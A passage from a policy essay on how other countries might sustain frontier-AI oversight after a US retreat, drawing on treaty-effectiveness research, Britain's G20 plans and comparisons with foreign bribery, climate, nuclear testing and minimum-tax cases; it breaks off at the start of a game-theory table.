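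Europe's response could also weaken its influence over American developers. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into their own AI projects. Europe would be safer from a cutoff if it had its own frontier models, but if it bought fewer American ones, American developers would have less reason to follow its rules.

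At the June G7 summit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models, according to the think tank CEPA. The offer would reassure allies, but Washington could also use it to bargain for lighter regulation of American companies.

### The objection from democratic choice

American voters elected a president who promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he repealed it. If companies then follow European rules in the United States as well, officials Americans cannot elect or remove are shaping the products Americans use. Vice-President Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. This objection to foreign rules is stronger for a small country with no frontier developer and no market large enough to influence one, because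 its citizens live with rules made in Brussels or Washington and have no vote in either.

The usual reply is that every state may set the terms for its own market. The United States inspects factories in India that make medicines for Americans, and few people would say that it is therefore governing India. Similarly, the EU does not require Anthropic to follow the AI Act in the United States. If the company applies the same tests everywhere, it does so because that is cheaper, and Congress can still pass a different law.

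This reply is persuasive for most duties on frontier models. An American loses little freedom when a company checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon. The reply would be less persuasive if the Commission made a developer change how its model discussed politics and the company found it too expensive to keep a separate American version. Europeans would then have settled a question on which Americans might reasonably disagree.

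The federal rollback also may not reflect a settled American choice. Trump ended the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, and Kerry cites polls in which large majorities support AI regulation. This doesn't give the Commission a mandate from Americans, but it weakens the claim that European rules override what Americans want.

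### What an agreement would add

The EU can regulate its own market without a treaty, but an international agreement could make its rules more useful to other countries and harder to retaliate against.

Common standards would reduce the cost of complying with rules in several markets. The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because, as Anthropic points out, governments have no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft would score each technique by how much dangerous capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. Governments could adopt a common scale and still decide for themselves how to respond to a high score.

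Under mutual recognition, each regulator would accept certain work done under another's rules. If Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a model for cyber risks, the Commission could rely on its results instead of repeating the tests. This would help an understaffed AI Office, but developers would look for the most lenient recognised tester, so the parties would need a minimum standard. The main weakness of the Brussels effect is that it can spread a company's safety work to other countries but not what officials learn about it. An agreement could address this by letting the AI Office share confidential findings with other governments.

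Protection from retaliation would be harder to achieve. Canada, acting alone, dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A group of countries with the same rule would be harder to single out and could answer tariffs together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body would give the EU allies on AI safety, but would not by itself oblige them to share the cost of a trade dispute.

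The existing international agreements mainly help regulators justify enforcement politically. The EU has said it will implement the Council of Europe's convention through the AI Act. Once the convention is in force, the Commission could defend its questions to American developers as part of an international commitment that the United States helped draft. But nothing in the convention, the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments obliges anyone to help a country that faces tariffs for enforcing its AI rules.

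## How agreements change politics and law inside countries

People can use an international agreement against their own government even if no foreign government will enforce it. The political scientist Beth Simmons developed this theory in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Governments seldom face consequences abroad for mistreating their own citizens, so Simmons looked for the effects of human-rights treaties in domestic politics. She found effects mostly in countries that were partly democratic. Other researchers have found no effect, or a harmful one. Even in Simmons's more hopeful account, a treaty mainly helps people whose country has ratified it. Neither the United States nor Britain has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention.

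### Agendas, courts and campaigns

Simmons names three channels through which a treaty can work at home: the national agenda, litigation and mobilisation.

A treaty can put a subject on the national agenda because a government considering ratification has to take a position on it. Action follows only if a minister or legislator with some control over the agenda takes up the subject. Switzerland is drafting AI rules because it decided to join the convention. Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it. There, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, and gives the convention its own section. But the committee's whole job is human rights, so it might well have asked for a bill without the convention.

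Litigation needs independent courts, a law that lets judges use the treaty, and claimants who know that someone has harmed them. British courts could make only limited use of the European Convention on Human Rights until the Human Rights Act of 1998 let people rely on it there. Ministers now cite that Act when legislators ask how they will protect rights from AI, as in a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). The AI convention is a long way from having a similar role, since it is not in force and, by early December 2026, there was no sign that any court had relied on it. The Joint Committee also found that people often don't know an AI system has affected them, which would make it hard to sue even under a strong law.

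In Simmons's account, whether people mobilise for a right depends on how much they value it and how likely they think they are to win it. Campaigners have begun to mobilise around the AI convention. In November 2026, groups including Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE wrote to the prime minister about the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI. Their letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), lists ratification among five demands. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* had urged the same step on the Joint Committee's inquiry. Until Britain ratifies the convention, though, these groups can't accuse it of breaking the convention's duties.

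Frontier AI is also a harder cause to organise around than most human rights. People who would be killed in a future AI-assisted attack don't know they would be its victims, whereas a prisoner tortured by guards knows what happened and who did it. The campaigners' letter focuses on present harms, such as systems that have led to Black people being denied housing and welfare. So domestic pressure based on the convention will probably do more for rules on such systems than for the testing of frontier models.

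Voluntary international agreements have affected domestic law mainly by influencing which issues lawmakers take up. For example, California made compulsory the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised in Seoul. The Hiroshima code has had less influence on legislation.

### What researchers have measured

In an early study, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had better records than those that hadn't. But after Hathaway adjusted for other differences between the countries, no treaty was reliably associated with better practice, and several were associated with worse practice. One possible reason is that governments earn praise for ratifying, which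 relieves the pressure on them to change.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They used yearly ratings of political killings, torture and imprisonment by governments around the world from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying more of the main UN human-rights treaties was not associated with better treatment, and was sometimes associated with worse. But governments tended to behave better where citizens had more ties to international campaigning organisations. They concluded that many governments ratified for show, but that campaigners still benefited from the growing legitimacy of human rights.

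Simmons agreed that campaigners mattered, but found that treaties helped them most in countries between stable democracy and dictatorship, where people had a reason to organise and some chance of success. Most people in stable democracies already had the rights the treaties covered, and demanding those rights in dictatorships was too dangerous. In the countries in between, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with less torture. Simmons also linked the UN convention on women's rights to more equal schooling for girls.

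In a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined the effects of treaties on human rights and other subjects. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 stronger studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not.

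*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, tells policymakers that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed likely to improve those weaker treaties. The AI convention has no penalties, so it lacks this feature. The review also found that successful treaties worked more through norms and socialisation, in which governments adjust to what others expect of them, than through slow legal change. That is somewhat encouraging for soft law, but less so for the hope that years of court cases will give the convention force.

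Trade treaties may be a hard model for AI agreements to follow. When a government breaks a trade treaty, foreign exporters lose money and press their own governments to respond. No comparable group of companies loses money when a government stops collecting the results of AI safety tests.

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Governments often choose to join treaties that they already intend to obey, which creates a selection problem for anyone measuring a treaty's effects. The EU, for example, had already passed the AI Act when it ratified the AI convention. If a researcher found in 2030 that the convention's parties regulated AI more strictly than other countries, the difference might mostly reflect the AI Act.

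Researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, so Simmons looked for factors that affect whether a country ratifies but should not otherwise affect how it treats people, such as how difficult its constitution makes ratification. If countries with easier procedures ratify more often and also treat people better, the treaty is a plausible cause. The method fails if the factor affects rights in some other way. Simmons also used the number of ratifications in a country's region, for example, but a wave of democratisation could lead to both more ratifications and better treatment.

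In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Yonatan Lupu (2013) compared governments that ratified human-rights treaties with similar governments that did not. To match them, Lupu estimated how willing each government was to make commitments, based on the treaties it had already joined or avoided. The women's-rights convention still seemed to improve women's rights, but the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

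Even the evidence from finance is disputed. Simmons found that countries usually complied after accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain currency payments. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that most of these countries were ready to comply before they accepted the rule. In a reply that year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared matched countries and found that the commitment still made a difference.

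Researchers later disputed the ratings. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors had become stricter, so a government that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2005 would get a worse rating in 2005. Because more countries had ratified treaties by then, the stricter ratings made treaties look harmful. After Fariss corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention had better records than those that had not. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the correction gave too much weight to rare mass killings. When they weighted common abuses such as torture more equally, the general improvement Fariss had found disappeared.

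Simmons (2023), in *Mobilizing Civil Rights*, attributes some of the most insistent scepticism to legal scholars who distrust quantitative methods in general. But Lupu, von Stein, and Cingranelli and Filippov all use such methods and disagree with her or with Fariss over how to apply them. The evidence shows that a treaty can help domestic campaigners under favourable conditions, but it doesn't justify expecting ratification alone to change what a government does.

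### When a government turns against the rule

If a government turns against a treaty rule that its country has already ratified, opponents can accuse ministers of breaking a promise, and judges may take the treaty into account. How the government responds may depend on how secure its leaders are. Conrad and Ritter (2014) argue that human-rights treaties encourage both protests and lawsuits. Leaders who fear losing power may respond to the protests with more repression, while secure leaders worry more about the courts and repress less.

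This evidence applies only loosely to AI. A human-rights treaty mostly requires a government to stop doing something, such as torturing prisoners. To restore frontier oversight, a government has to impose duties on private companies, which usually takes a new law and a capable regulator. A protest or lawsuit could therefore succeed without creating any new duty for a developer.

In the United States, opponents of the rollback can't use the convention in most of these ways because the country has signed but not ratified it. Simmons's results suggest the effect would be small even after ratification, since the United States is an established democracy where campaigners already have elections, state legislatures and strong courts. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 didn't wait for a treaty. Committees in the next Congress could put frontier oversight on the agenda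 despite the president's opposition and cite what allied countries have agreed. But that would depend far more on the election result than on the convention.

A government that is undecided about regulation may be easier to influence than one that opposes it. It may also use an international process as a reason to wait.

### Britain's choice to put international principles first

In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee asked the British government for a dedicated AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. The report's 20 recommendations would put duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

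Ten days later, a committee of senior MPs asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

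The Liaison Committee's transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), gives some of Burnham's reasons. He had been advised that the decisive choices about AI would be made during Britain's G20 presidency. He had also spoken to leading AI companies, and some people in the industry had told the government that it needed to intervene. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as saying that common principles would mean "we are all talking the same language".

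In September, Burnham also told the UN that Britain could act as an "honest broker", citing its ties with the United States, the EU and China, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

A practical argument for this order is that rules shared by several countries would be harder to avoid. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain's market is also much smaller than the EU's, so a developer might find it easier to withhold a model from Britain than to change it.

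The same committee still wants Britain to legislate now while pursuing an international convention. It identified ten gaps in British oversight of frontier AI, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and weak protection for whistleblowers. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Burnham whether the companies would really accept his principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

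In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) makes the related criticism that the government presents itself as a global leader while struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go. That could weaken its negotiating position, because other countries may wonder whether Britain would carry out what it proposes.

Burnham's own remarks are the best argument against waiting. He warned that waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). If ministers introduced a bill only after the summit, it would probably not become law before 2028. Britain would need its own legislation to carry out an agreement anyway, so it could save time by drafting a bill during the negotiations. Ministers could then set the technical thresholds by regulation once countries had agreed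 on them.

Still, the G20 plan doesn't explain all of Britain's delay, since Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and had not introduced them when Burnham took office in July 2026. His government also rejected a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, despite support from more than 70 MPs and peers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By late September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration that called for human control and mandatory requirements before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Ministers may therefore be postponing a choice about how strict to be, whether the rules are British or international.

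The government is still pursuing some legislation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Elle Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers proposed in October adding a clause giving them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. But if Parliament passes it with that clause, British officials could gain legal power to test frontier models before the G20 has agreed on anything.

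## Past cases in which a leading state pulled back

The United States has retreated from shared rules before, and other countries have had to decide whether to carry on without it. They faced this choice over foreign bribery, climate change, nuclear testing and the taxation of large companies. All four agreements survived in some form, but only on nuclear testing did countries largely keep to the rule itself. Five conditions help to explain the difference:

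- whether other countries can act against the same companies
- whether outsiders can see a breach
- whether the retreating state still gains from the rule, and would lose that gain by breaking it
- how concentrated the activity is
- how fast harm follows a breach

### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies, and for foreign ones listed on American stock exchanges, to bribe foreign officials. American companies complained for years that their competitors faced no such rule. Some European governments even let companies claim bribes as tax deductions. The United States responded by spreading the rule abroad through the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which now has 46 parties.

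On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act unless the Attorney General made an exception. The pause could have lasted 180 days and been extended by another 180, according to ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*. It ended after four months, when the department issued narrower guidelines. Prosecutors now consider whether a case involves drug cartels, harm to identifiable American competitors, national security, or strong signs of corrupt intent by particular people. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that bribery with no bearing on American interests "should be left to our foreign counterparts".

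The convention obliges those countries to make foreign bribery a crime. Its Article 5 also bars "considerations of national economic interest" from influencing prosecutions. This bar is hard to reconcile with *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025), an order whose full title gives its purpose as furthering "American Economic and National Security".

The parties review one another's enforcement through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. The country under review cannot veto the findings, as the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains, and the group publishes every report. If a country keeps failing to carry out the convention, the group can send a delegation to its ministers or issue a public statement of concern, but it cannot prosecute a company itself.

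Peer review seems to have had an effect in the past. *How Washington Is Weaponizing Anticorruption Law* (2026), an essay by Crippa, Malesky and Picci in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that reviewers, who had concentrated on the wording of laws, began around 2009 to look at actual prosecutions. There were 25% fewer cases of corruption in the next four years than in the previous four. But the United States was also prosecuting heavily in those years, so the reviews may not explain the whole drop.

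Six weeks after the pause began, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a taskforce. All three countries can prosecute bribery abroad that has a link to them. The founding statement, the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025), sets up one group to discuss strategy and another to propose cooperation on cases. The head of Britain's Serious Fraud Office said the taskforce was "in no way a reaction" to the American pause. By the end of 2025 the taskforce had no public results, and its leaders had warned that results would come only in the medium or long term.

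Gibson Dunn's counts of enforcement actions by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which share responsibility for the Act, show how far American activity fell:

| Period | US enforcement actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 126 | 32 |
| 2017–2020 | 164 | 41 |
| 2021–2024 | 96 | 24 |
| 2025 | 8 | 8 |

The pause explains part of the fall in 2025, and the numbers had already dropped under President Biden. Cases also take years to build, so the count for one year partly reflects decisions by an earlier government. But the government also has less capacity to build new cases. The Justice Department's specialist unit ended 2025 with about a dozen prosecutors, less than half as many as a year earlier. Jaeger reported in Compliance Week that the SEC brought no cases in 2025, for the first time since 1999. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption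 Insights* (2026) found no new SEC cases by mid-July 2026.

Enforcement has continued. In July 2026 the Justice Department reached a settlement with Scoular, an agricultural company in Nebraska. In October it obtained a guilty plea in a case that dates back to charges announced in 2013, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). The department has also dropped large cases. In May 2026 prosecutors asked a court to drop charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged scheme to bribe Indian officials, arguing that India was better placed to deal with the matter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026).

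Other countries have kept enforcing their foreign-bribery laws, but their enforcement has not risen enough to offset the American decline. France settled three foreign-bribery cases with companies in 2025, for between €558,000 and €22.8 million. In May 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached a deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics, its first since 2021. In such agreements, a company pays and cooperates to avoid a trial. Ultra Electronics paid £14.8 million in fines and costs. By comparison, a single American settlement in 2025, with a telecommunications company in Guatemala, was worth $118 million. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) found that most of the countries active in foreign-bribery enforcement in 2025 had been active before.

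These prosecutors also mostly pursued companies based in their own countries. Foreign officials can penalize American firms, as Swiss authorities did in 2025 when they fined the local units of Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. But those fines were for weak controls against money laundering, and the larger was only about $3.8 million.

Investors expected the pause to help companies with a record of suspected bribery. In *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) studied 261 companies that had faced investigation or enforcement under the Act. On the day of the order, the companies' shares rose 0.69 percentage points more than predicted from earlier share prices, adding about $39 billion to their combined value. The average gain of $160 million was slightly more than the average fine under the Act.

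A day's share prices suggest that investors had seen American enforcement as a real cost and did not expect other countries to replace it, though they can't show whether anyone paid more bribes. In their essay, the same researchers report that between June and December 2025 the value of American companies with such records rose by 16%, while that of comparable foreign companies fell below its level before the pause. They conclude that investors expect the United States to spare its own firms and pursue foreign ones. This later evidence is weaker, because tariffs and much else affected American and foreign shares differently over those months.

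The main obstacle to other countries taking over from the United States was the secrecy of bribery. They had the legal power to prosecute, but bribes have to be found first, and for decades American investigators found most of them. The United States started about 59% of all cases under the convention. Sixteen parties had not reported a single penalty by the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). A shared legal duty did not give those countries the investigators or the will to take over.

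### Climate

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse-gas emissions and reports on its progress. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. The United States left the agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered US withdrawal from the UN's 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

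Leaving the Paris Agreement does not in itself raise emissions. The larger loss came from changes in domestic policy, including in July 2025, when Congress reduced tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars. No other country had followed the United States out of the agreement by January 2026. The remaining parties kept their targets but did not promise extra emissions cuts to cover the American share.

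The most organised attempt at compensation came from inside the United States. After Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, states, cities and companies promised to keep working towards the national target of cutting emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. In 2018 America's Pledge, a project led by Michael Bloomberg and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, added up the promises. It calculated that existing commitments, together with market trends and remaining federal policies, would bring emissions to 17% below the 2005 level, about two-thirds of the way to the target.

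The forecast was close. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that American emissions were about 20% below their 2005 level in 2024 and rose by 2.4% in 2025, which leaves them about 18% below. But states and companies did not supply two-thirds of the reduction. Much of it came from power companies replacing coal with cheaper gas, which many would have done anyway, and the federal government under Biden pursued its own climate policy for four of the intervening years. The share that the pledges produced is unknown, and probably much smaller.

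In 2024, Rhodium projected that US emissions in 2035 would be 38–56% below their 2005 level. A year later, after the change in federal policy, it projected a cut of 26–35%. Both projections include state policies, so the difference of 12 to 21 percentage points is the loss that states have not made up for. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress that countries' pledges had made in lowering expected warming.

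U.S. states could not do more partly because their authority ends at their borders. The 24 states in the main climate alliance contain just over half of the U.S. population, but Texas, which has the highest emissions of any state, is not a member. The federal government has also tried to limit what willing states can do. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked California's permission to set stricter rules for new cars, much as the administration later set out to remove state AI laws.

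Foreign governments have even less power over these emitters. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which affects an American factory that exports to Europe but not a power station in Texas that serves Texans. The decisive factor was therefore that others could not act against the same emitters. National inventories and independent estimates clearly showed the missed target, but this did not help much because nobody could enforce the target.

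### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 178 ratifications but has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

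The United States had championed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and President Clinton was the first leader to sign it. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but the United States, which had stopped explosive testing in 1992, did not resume. The United States and the other signatories paid for a monitoring network and ran it through a provisional organisation in Vienna.

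Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, there have been ten known tests, two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. None of the three countries had signed the treaty. The treaty doesn't fully explain the decline, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before it existed. But China and France stopped only in 1996, as the negotiations ended, and no signatory is known to have carried out a full-scale test since.

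The network now has about 300 stations and laboratories. They detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Vienna organisation passes the data to member states, which make their own judgement. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

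The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted mainly because the United States benefited from it and would have lost that benefit by testing. The United States had carried out about half of all the tests in history, more than 20 times as many as China, and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. An American test would have given China and Russia a reason to resume, and China had more to learn from testing than the United States did. Because tests could be detected, each country could be fairly confident that the others were keeping to the moratorium.

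On 30 October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November Vladimir Putin asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing to test. Trump's announcement was thus enough to make Russia consider preparations, though it also reminded the Americans of the disadvantages of resuming explosive tests.

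The next strain came from the limits of what the network can detect. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Vienna organisation said it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that they were too weak for it to establish a cause. Its network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Below that level, a state can allege cheating without proving it, and the accused state can't easily clear itself. If enough officials believe such allegations, the bargain will weaken even if nobody has cheated.

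### The minimum corporate tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay tax of at least 15% in every country where they operate. The rule's designers, working through the OECD, expected some governments to stay out, so they let the others collect the missing tax.

Suppose an American company pays only 5% on the profits of its subsidiary in a tax haven. The haven can collect the other 10 percentage points itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect the shortfall. Under this last rule, France could tax an American company on undertaxed profits in a third country, without any action by Congress.

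Congress never put the agreement into American law. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that it had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare responses to foreign taxes that reached American companies. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors from countries that used the backstop rule or other taxes that Washington considered unfair.

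In June 2025 the other G7 members gave way and agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from both the home-country rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped the threatened tax. On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption, effective from the start of that year. They justified it partly by citing America's own minimum taxes. But the American tax on foreign profits averages profits and taxes across countries, so high tax paid in Germany can offset low tax in a haven.

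Under the exemption, a tax haven or any other host country may still charge American companies its own 15% minimum tax on local profits, and many now do. Before the deal, host countries had a strong reason to collect this tax, because another government would otherwise take the money. That reason has largely gone for American companies. A host country could now drop its minimum tax to try to attract them, although the parties have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and look for such effects.

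It is too early to measure what the exemption costs. In January 2024, before the exemption, the OECD estimated that the full system would raise $155–192 billion a year and cut the share of the world's company profits taxed below 15% from 36% to about 7%. The first returns under the new rules were due in mid-2026, but they cover 2024, two years before the exemption began.

Foreign governments' power to tax American companies without American consent decided this case. Because of it, Washington had to negotiate rather than ignore the agreement. But it also gave Washington a reason to retaliate, and the size of the American market made that threat serious. The other countries kept the part of the rule that taxes profits earned on their own territory and gave up the part that applied to profits earned elsewhere.

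### The cases compared with frontier AI

| Condition | Foreign bribery | Climate | Nuclear testing | Minimum tax | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others act against the same companies? | Yes, if the case has a link to them | Only through imports | No; the actors are states | Yes, but they gave up part of this power | Yes, in their own markets |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, except very small explosions | Tax authorities usually can | Seldom, before release |
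| Would the retreating state lose by breaking the rule? | A little, over time | Little | A great deal | Little | Disputed |
| Is the activity concentrated? | No | No | Yes, in a few states | Partly, in several thousand groups | Yes, in a few companies |
| Does harm arrive slowly enough for a response? | Usually | Slowly, but it is hard to reverse | Usually | Yes | Not reliably |
| How far did others make up for the retreat? | Little so far | Partly | Largely | Partly | Partly, through EU law |

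Legal power over the same companies did not guarantee success. Prosecutors in other countries had that power in bribery cases but have replaced little of the American effort. The nuclear test moratorium, however, held even though no country could punish the United States for a test. Four cases are too few to rank the conditions with confidence. Three of the retreats were also made by the same president and are only a year or two old, so the conclusions about bribery and tax could still change.

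On the first condition, frontier AI most resembles the minimum tax, because the European Commission can act against American developers that sell in Europe. The tax case suggests that if Washington threatens serious retaliation, European governments would probably keep the rules that apply to sales on their territory and bargain away those that apply inside American laboratories. That would be a considerable loss, because the Commission's claim to oversee models used only inside a company is already the least certain part of its authority.

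Frontier AI is harder to observe. Outsiders can test a finished model, as tax inspectors can examine a company's accounts, but they can't easily see how a developer uses an unreleased model internally or find test results it decided not to publish. A hidden failure of oversight is therefore hard to detect, like a bribe. The comparison is discouraging because the bribery convention has had mandatory reviews since 1999, and the countries that enforce it less strictly still haven't taken over the American caseload. The AI instruments have nothing as strong as those reviews.

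People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and the two are similar in how concentrated they are. A few companies build the leading models, most of them in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the known computing power, so inspectors would have few places to visit. But this concentration also gives the US government more control. If many countries had frontier developers, an American retreat from oversight would leave most of those developers under other regulators.

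The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion without the testing state's cooperation because the shock wave crosses borders. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of power, but satellite images and electricity bills don't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

The hardest condition to judge is whether the United States would lose by abandoning AI oversight. The test ban preserved an American lead in nuclear knowledge, and a verified limit on frontier AI might do the same for AI. American companies would also gain if Chinese developers had to protect their models from theft and report accidents. But delaying an AI model can cost its developer billions of dollars, while nuclear tests earned no money. The administration also believes that restraint would help China catch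 up, and without reliable verification it has some reason to doubt that China would hold back too.

If the United States pulled back and China and others followed, it would face more danger from their models. The prospect of a similar loss helped keep it from testing nuclear weapons. But so far Washington has treated foreign AI rules mainly as a burden on its companies, as it did with the global minimum tax. The National Security Agency's secret reviews of models suggest that officials want protection from the dangers without accepting a shared rule.

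Frontier AI differs most from the other four cases in speed. Prosecutors can punish a bribe years later. The Guatemalan company that settled in November 2025 had paid bribes between 2012 and 2018, and a future American government could still bring charges over many bribes that companies pay today. A tax authority can likewise collect a company's unpaid taxes from earlier years. But once someone has copied a model's weights, no later government can recover every copy, and an attack that a model made possible can be over before a regulator starts investigating.

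The rules in the other cases also change more slowly than a rule for AI would. A nuclear explosion is the same event in 2026 as in 1996, and a 15% minimum tax rate doesn't need regular updating, so other countries could preserve these rules while the United States was absent and expect them to still fit when it returned. A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities may need revision within months. Other countries would have to keep developing it during an American absence, and they would need access to new models to do so.

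Other countries also had more to build on after the earlier retreats. American prosecutors had enforced the bribery law for almost half a century, and foreign prosecutors knew their methods, case files and former colleagues. Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers lasted only 15 months, so foreign regulators had little American practice to continue.

Finally, an AI developer can leave a market in a way that most businesses covered by the other rules can't. A mining company that wants a country's minerals has to operate there, and a power station can't avoid emitting carbon by withdrawing from the European market. An AI company can switch off access to a model in Europe within hours, and the US government can force it to, as happened with Fable 5.

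## What a stronger agreement would need

No authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one. A stronger AI agreement would have to make membership worth more to a government than staying out, and let each member check that the others were complying. Negotiators have solved both problems before, most successfully in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The leading producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were in that treaty from the start, but nobody knows how to get the government of the country that leads in AI to join an equivalent one.

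### Ten states and a shared danger

The economist Scott Barrett published the best-known model of the problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simplified version has ten identical states, each of which can restrain its AI developers or leave them alone. A state that restrains them loses 3.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, because a dangerous model can do harm anywhere. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5.

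| States that restrain | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
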